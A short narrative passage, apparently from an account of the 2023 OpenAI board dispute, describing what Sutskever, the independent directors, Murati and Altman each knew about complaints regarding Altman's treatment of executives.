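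Sutskever came closest to knowing all the warning signs. He had been at OpenAI during the Anthropic split, sat on the board when it discussed ChatGPT, and had Murati's screenshots. The independent directors did not know as much as he did until autumn 2023. Before then, they knew about the approvals and the fund but much less about how Altman treated his executives. Murati knew how he treated them but much less about the approvals and the fund.

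Altman also knew about many of these complaints, since people had made several of them directly to him. He had survived all of them, so he had good reason to expect to survive another.
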